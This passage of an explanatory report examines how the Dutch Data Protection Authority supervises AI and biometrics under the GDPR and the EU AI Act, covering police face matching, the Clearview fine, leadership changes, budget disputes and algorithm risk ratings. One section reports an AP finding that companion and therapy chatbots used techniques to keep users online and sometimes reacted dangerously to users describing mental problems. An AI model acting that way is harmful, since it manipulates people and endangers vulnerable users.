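The Justice and Security Inspectorate would remain a sector supervisor. The advice recommended close cooperation with the inspectorate because it has a good view of how the police use AI, and named it as an interested supervisor for the bans on live identification and crime prediction. If officers routinely accepted the software's first suggestion without a proper comparison, the AP could treat this as a breach of the AI Act. The inspectorate could examine the causes, such as poor training or pressure to close cases. The AP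 can require a correction, but the inspectorate may be better placed to find out whether the correction changes how officers work.

The police can leave sensitive operational data out of their reports under the AI Act. However, DATUREX GmbH's *Recital 159*, a copy of part of the Act's explanatory text, states that the supervisor of these systems should have access to all personal data being processed. It adds that limits on operational data do not reduce existing powers under the police data directive. The AP's data protection staff could therefore be entitled to files that the police withheld from the AP's AI Act staff. Because the two groups are separate, the AP would need clear internal rules on when they may share such information.

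### The Clearview fine

The AP's best-known biometric case shows that existing law already restricts facial recognition databases. Clearview AI, an American company, collected more than 30 billion photographs from the internet, converted the faces into biometric codes and sold searches to police and intelligence services. In September 2024 the AP announced a €30.5 million fine under the GDPR. It found that Clearview had built the database illegally, had not adequately informed people and had not responded properly to requests for access to their data. The AP also ordered Clearview to stop the violations, with additional penalties of up to €5.1 million if it did not, and warned that Dutch organisations may not use the service.

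Clearview argued that European law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the European Union, and called the decision unenforceable. It did not file an objection with the AP, so it lost the right to appeal. But the AP cannot easily collect a fine from a company without European assets. Clearview had not changed its practices after the French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, so the AP said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Clearview does not appear to have paid the Dutch fine.

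The AI Act's scraping ban now explicitly covers this kind of database, which should simplify the legal argument, but it does not solve the problem of collection. The AP can have more effect on potential Dutch customers, because they are within its reach and it can order them to stop using such a service.

### Guidance and smaller cases

The AP has taken a strict line on face recognition in the Netherlands. In 2020 it formally warned a supermarket that had used cameras to compare visitors' faces with those of people banned from the shop. The owner wanted to prevent theft and protect staff, but the AP considered this insufficient. It said that people do not give explicit consent by walking into a shop, and that the security exception in Dutch law is for far weightier interests, such as protecting a nuclear power station. The supermarket had already switched the system off after the AP asked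 about it.

In 2024 the AP published a legal framework for face recognition, mainly for privacy professionals, which explains when the GDPR applies and how narrow the exceptions are. That autumn it began asking companies, public bodies and researchers for input on the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, including the one on emotion recognition at work and in education. These consultations let the AP collect practical examples before it had the power to enforce the bans, but organisations cannot rely on them as formal rulings.

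The AP's record on the police is much thinner, and it does not appear to have published a fine or formal order concerning police face matching or crime prediction. This does not mean the systems are lawful, especially as the AP has little capacity to investigate on its own initiative.

### The police's case and the criticism

The police's argument for face matching is strongest in a case like the jeweller's. Officers have an image but no name, and they could not realistically compare it by hand with a large collection of photographs. The CATCH software suggests possible matches and trained specialists compare the faces, so the police treat the result as a lead for further investigation. Predictions about places are meant to help the police send a limited number of officers where they are most likely to be useful.

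These aims are reasonable, and the Act allows for them, but Dutch rights groups have little confidence that the police keep to the conditions. On 31 July 2026, Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom's *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026) urged Geert Potjewijd, the AP's new chair, to put more effort into enforcement. The two organisations accuse the police of using face recognition without following privacy rules and of unlawfully processing data on a large scale in the name of public order. They also want the government to stop using profiling algorithms, which they say discriminate against groups such as Muslims, migrants and people with low incomes.

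The letter from Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom is advocacy, and most of its evidence comes from their own publications. Their most serious allegation is fairly specific, though. They write that the police have acknowledged unlawful data processing several times in legal proceedings, yet have neither removed the records nor changed their instructions. If so, another guidance document will not help much. The organisations argue that public bodies know their duties and refuse to change, so the time for raising awareness is over.

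The AP could act on part of this criticism without waiting for the implementation act. It can already order the police to stop unlawful processing of data or delete records. Unlike Clearview, the police operate in the Netherlands and cannot avoid a Dutch order by staying abroad. The new law would give the AP access to the supplier, including its test results and training data, and the power to deal with a faulty system at its source. An investigation into how the police use CATCH today would mainly require staff and a decision to make it a priority.

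## What Aleid Wolfsen, Sven Stevenson and the AP have argued

Whether the AP makes police algorithms a priority now depends partly on its new chair. Aleid Wolfsen, a former mayor of Utrecht, led the authority for ten years from 2016. Geert Potjewijd succeeded him on 1 August 2026, according to Meijer and Brand in *New chair of the Netherlands’ DPA*. Wolfsen made his statements up to July 2026 as sitting chair, but they do not bind Potjewijd. The AP's published reports are the institution's positions and remain so under a new chair.

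The same distinction applies to Sven Stevenson of the algorithm directorate, which publishes its half-yearly reports in the AP's name. The reports' positions on risk control, standards, registration and cooperation are therefore the AP's and are not evidence of his personal opinions. The personal statements discussed below come from Wolfsen, Potjewijd and another board member.

### A new chair from a law firm

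Potjewijd has a five-year term, renewable once. He spent 27 years at the law firm De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek, where he defended companies such as TikTok and Uber against privacy claims, according to Dutch News' *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP* (2026). The AP fined Uber €290 million in 2024, its highest fine ever. Monterie reported that Bits of Freedom and other critics think his work for such companies harms the credibility a chair needs, while others see it as useful expertise. Wolfsen came from politics with little knowledge of privacy law.

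Until May 2027, Potjewijd may not take part in discussions about several big technology companies that he or his firm represented, according to Drimble's *Voorzitter Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens moet afzijdig blijven over ex-klanten* (2026). The restriction ends seven months before the Annex III rules start to apply, so for now it matters mainly for data protection cases. Under the draft implementation act, a board member other than the chair would be responsible for AI Act decisions anyway.

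Potjewijd's known remarks on AI are too general to show whether he shares Wolfsen's priorities. When the cabinet approved his appointment in May 2026, he called the AP's work as regulator important because digital technology and AI affect everyone's life.

### Wolfsen on chatbots

In February 2025 the AP published an analysis of nine popular companion and therapy chatbots. It found that the chatbots used techniques to keep people online, answered less well in Dutch than in English and sometimes reacted dangerously when users described mental problems. Dutch News (2025) reported that they rarely pointed users in a crisis to professional help. Wolfsen made a modest demand at the time, that the apps tell users they are not talking to a person and be open about what happens to their data.

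In a farewell interview published in the newspaper *Reformatorisch Dagblad* on 6 July 2026, Wolfsen also said that people throw their whole lives into chatbots and never get them back. According to Drimble's *Vertrekkend AP-baas Aleid Wolfsen* (2026), he said that Europe has the best protection of fundamental rights in the world.

These two statements are in tension, because European law lets people ask a company to delete their data. But deletion cannot undo what a company has already done with a conversation, and the right depends on companies responding properly. A month earlier, Wolfsen had called it worrying that many organisations at first respond wrongly when people use their privacy rights (Monterie, 2026, *Klachtenregen bij Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*). Organisations have one month to answer a request for access, but regularly answer late or not at all.

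### Wolfsen on American technology

In a radio interview on 19 June 2026, Wolfsen warned that half of the Dutch government would come to a standstill the next day if the American president wanted it. According to NPO Radio 1's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, he said this because President Trump had just asked the American company Anthropic to block foreign access to two advanced AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Wolfsen was struck that the company had obeyed even though Trump had used no legal power. He also recalled that judges at the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to Gmail and to payment services because the president disliked their decisions.

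Both examples support the narrower claim that American companies may cut off foreign users at their government's request. They do not show how likely a shutdown of half the government is, and the shutdown claim is better read as a warning than an estimate.

Wolfsen's proposal was also narrower than the headline suggests. He wanted governments to take only sensitive data away from American companies, including health data, contacts between citizens and government, and banking systems. He wanted large public bodies to have exit strategies so that they could quickly move their data or switch to an alternative, and he urged European governments to develop their own AI systems and storage. He praised Amsterdam and Copenhagen for reducing their dependence. He also welcomed the Dutch government's decision to block an American takeover of Solvinity, which runs the infrastructure behind DigiD, the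 login for Dutch public services.

Little of this falls within the AP's future role under the AI Act. The AP can urge a ministry to draw up an exit plan and can act against unlawful transfers of personal data, but the Act would not let it choose the ministry's suppliers.

### How the AP rates Dutch control of AI

The AP's institutional position is easiest to follow in its algorithm directorate's half-yearly reports. In the sixth, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, dated February 2026, the directorate rated nine aspects of how the Netherlands controls algorithms and AI, on a scale from "on course" through "needs attention" and "needs increased attention" to "insufficient progress".

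| Aspect | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Grip on fast-changing technology | Increased attention | Increased attention |
| Understanding and control of new risks | Increased attention | Increased attention |
| Development of a national AI ecosystem | Attention | On course |
| Public trust, awareness and knowledge | On course | On course |
| Legal frameworks and powers for supervision | Attention | Insufficient progress |
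| Usable technical standards | Increased attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Learning from incidents | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Governance, risk control and auditing | Increased attention | Increased attention |

The number of aspects with the lowest rating rose from two to four in half a year. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the AP has an interest in one of them because it is waiting for the powers that rating concerns. Still, the two ratings that fell are easy to check, since both the standards and the Dutch bill are late.

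On 16 March 2026 the AP used these findings to urge the new government to implement the Act faster. It added that organisations often label AI systems as ordinary algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). This mislabelling matters because an organisation that does not think it uses AI will not look up its duties under the Act.

At the time, the postponement of the high-risk rules was still a European proposal. The AP blamed the delay mainly on the slow appointment of supervisors, the lack of funding for them, and missing standards and tools. It argued that organisations should use the extra time to classify their systems, assign responsibility internally and work out what documentation they need.

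The AP also wants algorithm registration to become mandatory for public bodies soon. The Netherlands has a public algorithm register, but registration is rarely compulsory, so the register lists only some of the algorithms that public bodies use. If a municipality uses an unregistered system to select residents for fraud checks, a resident may never learn that there is a system to object to. Registration would help residents, journalists and supervisors begin to examine such a system, though it would not make the system fair.

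The AP also found that organisations often keep incidents hidden and prepare too little for the future duty to report serious ones. It therefore asked the cabinet to invest in the register and in a common framework for government algorithms, and to give supervisors enough capacity to offer guidance and share knowledge with each other.

The directorate also follows newer risks, including those from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement. Their mistakes can have larger effects because they act more independently and have access to more data. The AP wants developers to work on new controls alongside the agents. In an answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the government referred to an AP warning about experimental AI assistants and added that it can become unclear who is responsible for what an assistant does. The AP recommended stress tests for risks that could spread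 through a whole sector, such as those from algorithmic trading.

### Job applicants and debtors

The February 2026 edition focused on recruitment. Employers use AI for tasks ranging from writing vacancies to holding video interviews with virtual recruiters, and applicants use it to polish their letters and CVs. The AP treats the protection of rights as a condition for using AI. A provider should be able to show that its system helps select the most suitable candidate and does not discriminate, and to show how the system assessed a particular person. The employer must also look at the whole procedure, because a fair test is of little use to an applicant whom an earlier filter has already removed for a bad reason.

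The AP was particularly critical of online assessments. Some employers use games as a first filter, and outsiders cannot tell how a game predicts whether someone will be good at the job. In another type of test, the employer sees more detailed results than the applicant. The applicant might see only a friendly general profile while the employer sees a low score for dealing with stress. Applicants cannot dispute a score they don't know exists, and the AP considers this hard to reconcile with the right to an explanation.

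These examples do not show how often this happens. The AP acknowledged that there is only a limited public overview of which systems exist and who uses them. It planned to improve that overview during 2026, and to check whether job platforms meet the transparency requirements of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms.

In October 2026 the AP sampled debt collection agencies and found that they use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and the internet for information about debtors, including bank details and social media activity. Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) gives no sample size, so the finding doesn't show how many agencies use these tools.

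The AP sees risks of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment when agencies use AI to collect debts. An agency might offer one debtor a payment plan but take another straight to court because a system confused that person with someone of the same name. Board member Katja Mur pointed out that debt collection can have serious consequences for people and that AI makes mistakes. The AP therefore wants a human employee to be involved in every important decision and to answer for it. Without enough time and information to disagree with the system, that employee would provide little protection.

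### Does the AP need more money?

The AP says it needs €100 million a year. A €3.1 million cut will leave it with €56.8 million in 2027, Monterie reported. That cut is €3.8 million smaller than the government had planned a year earlier, but larger cuts will follow. In 2030 the AP would have €49.4 million, about 18 per cent less than in 2026 and half of what it asks for. Sandra Molenaar, director of the Dutch consumers' association, called it incomprehensible to weaken supervision while data breaches and the use of AI increase.

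The workload figures support part of this complaint. Complaints and tips rose from roughly 7,700 in 2024 to more than 13,500 in 2025, when the AP also received 39,407 data breach reports. Cases in which criminals took over an account rose from 607 to 1,742, according to Hart van Nederland's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), and the AP warned that AI is making such attacks easier.

But some of the increase in complaints may be temporary. Health care drew more complaints than any other sector, and over half of those concerned a single breach at Clinical Diagnostics, a laboratory that had handled samples from cervical cancer screening. Most of the other complaints Monterie describes are about ordinary privacy problems, such as organisations that refuse to delete data or employers that watch staff through cameras. The complaints show that the AP is busy, but they are a poor basis for estimating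 the cost of supervising AI.

That cost is still unknown. In 2024 the economic affairs ministry gave the RDI and the algorithm directorate a combined €3.1 million to prepare for supervision, according to a government answer in Tweede Kamer (2024). This amount is a poor guide to the eventual cost, because preparing advice is much cheaper than testing software and defending fines in court. In April 2026 the intended authorities were still working out the financial consequences, and the cabinet does not appear to have published a total since. The AP's €100 million is for the whole authority, so it can't settle the cost either.

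There is also a dispute about whether the AP spends its money well. In a 2025 committee debate (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the VVD member Dral criticised the growth of the AP's budget and the costs caused by legal positions Dral considered untenable. That July, in response to an independent evaluation of the AP, the state secretary wrote that an inquiry into efficient spending would not harm the AP's independence (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2025). This seems right as long as the inquiry examines costs and leaves the choice of cases to the AP.

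The case against giving the AP a large new task and a smaller budget is strong, but the case for exactly €100 million is much weaker. The AP has chosen mass surveillance, AI and digital resilience as its themes for 2026 to 2028, according to ICTRecht's *What the Dutch Data Protection Authority will focus on in 2026*. Without extra money, more work on one of them will mean less work on something else. The PRO party asked the cabinet to promise that this would not happen, and D66 asked whether the cabinet agreed that existing supervision must not suffer.

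### Regulatory burden and innovation

Others worry that supervision will hold back useful technology. In written questions collected by the Tweede Kamer, the VVD called AI an important source of productivity growth, said the Netherlands was already far behind China and the United States, and asked whether the whole country could become a regulatory sandbox. D66 asked how start-ups with little legal capacity would get access to the sandbox and what the rules would mean for developers of open-source AI. JA21 worried that changing European rules would leave companies unsure of their obligations.

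The AP responds that uncertainty is also harmful, because companies that do not know whether their system is high-risk may delay a harmless product or invest in the wrong safeguards. It is therefore working with the European AI Office on guidance, which it puts out for public consultation where possible so that the guidance fits practice. It has also said that it will act when concerns about legislation unnecessarily hinder innovation.

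This is a better answer to JA21 than to the VVD. Clear guidance can reduce the legal advice a start-up needs, but the start-up must still write the required documents. The draft act would also let supervisors charge companies for supervision, which could ease the AP's budget problem but add to the burden on companies.

Guidance must also be correct to be useful. Meijer and Brand, lawyers at Kennedy Van der Laan, describe Wolfsen's reading of "legitimate interest" as ultra-strict and say it caused major controversies. The GDPR sometimes lets organisations use personal data without consent on this basis, which AI developers often rely on for training data. If the AP interprets a rule too strictly, companies may abandon lawful projects long before a court can correct the interpretation. An overly lenient interpretation harms applicants and debtors, who usually do not know that a system was involved.
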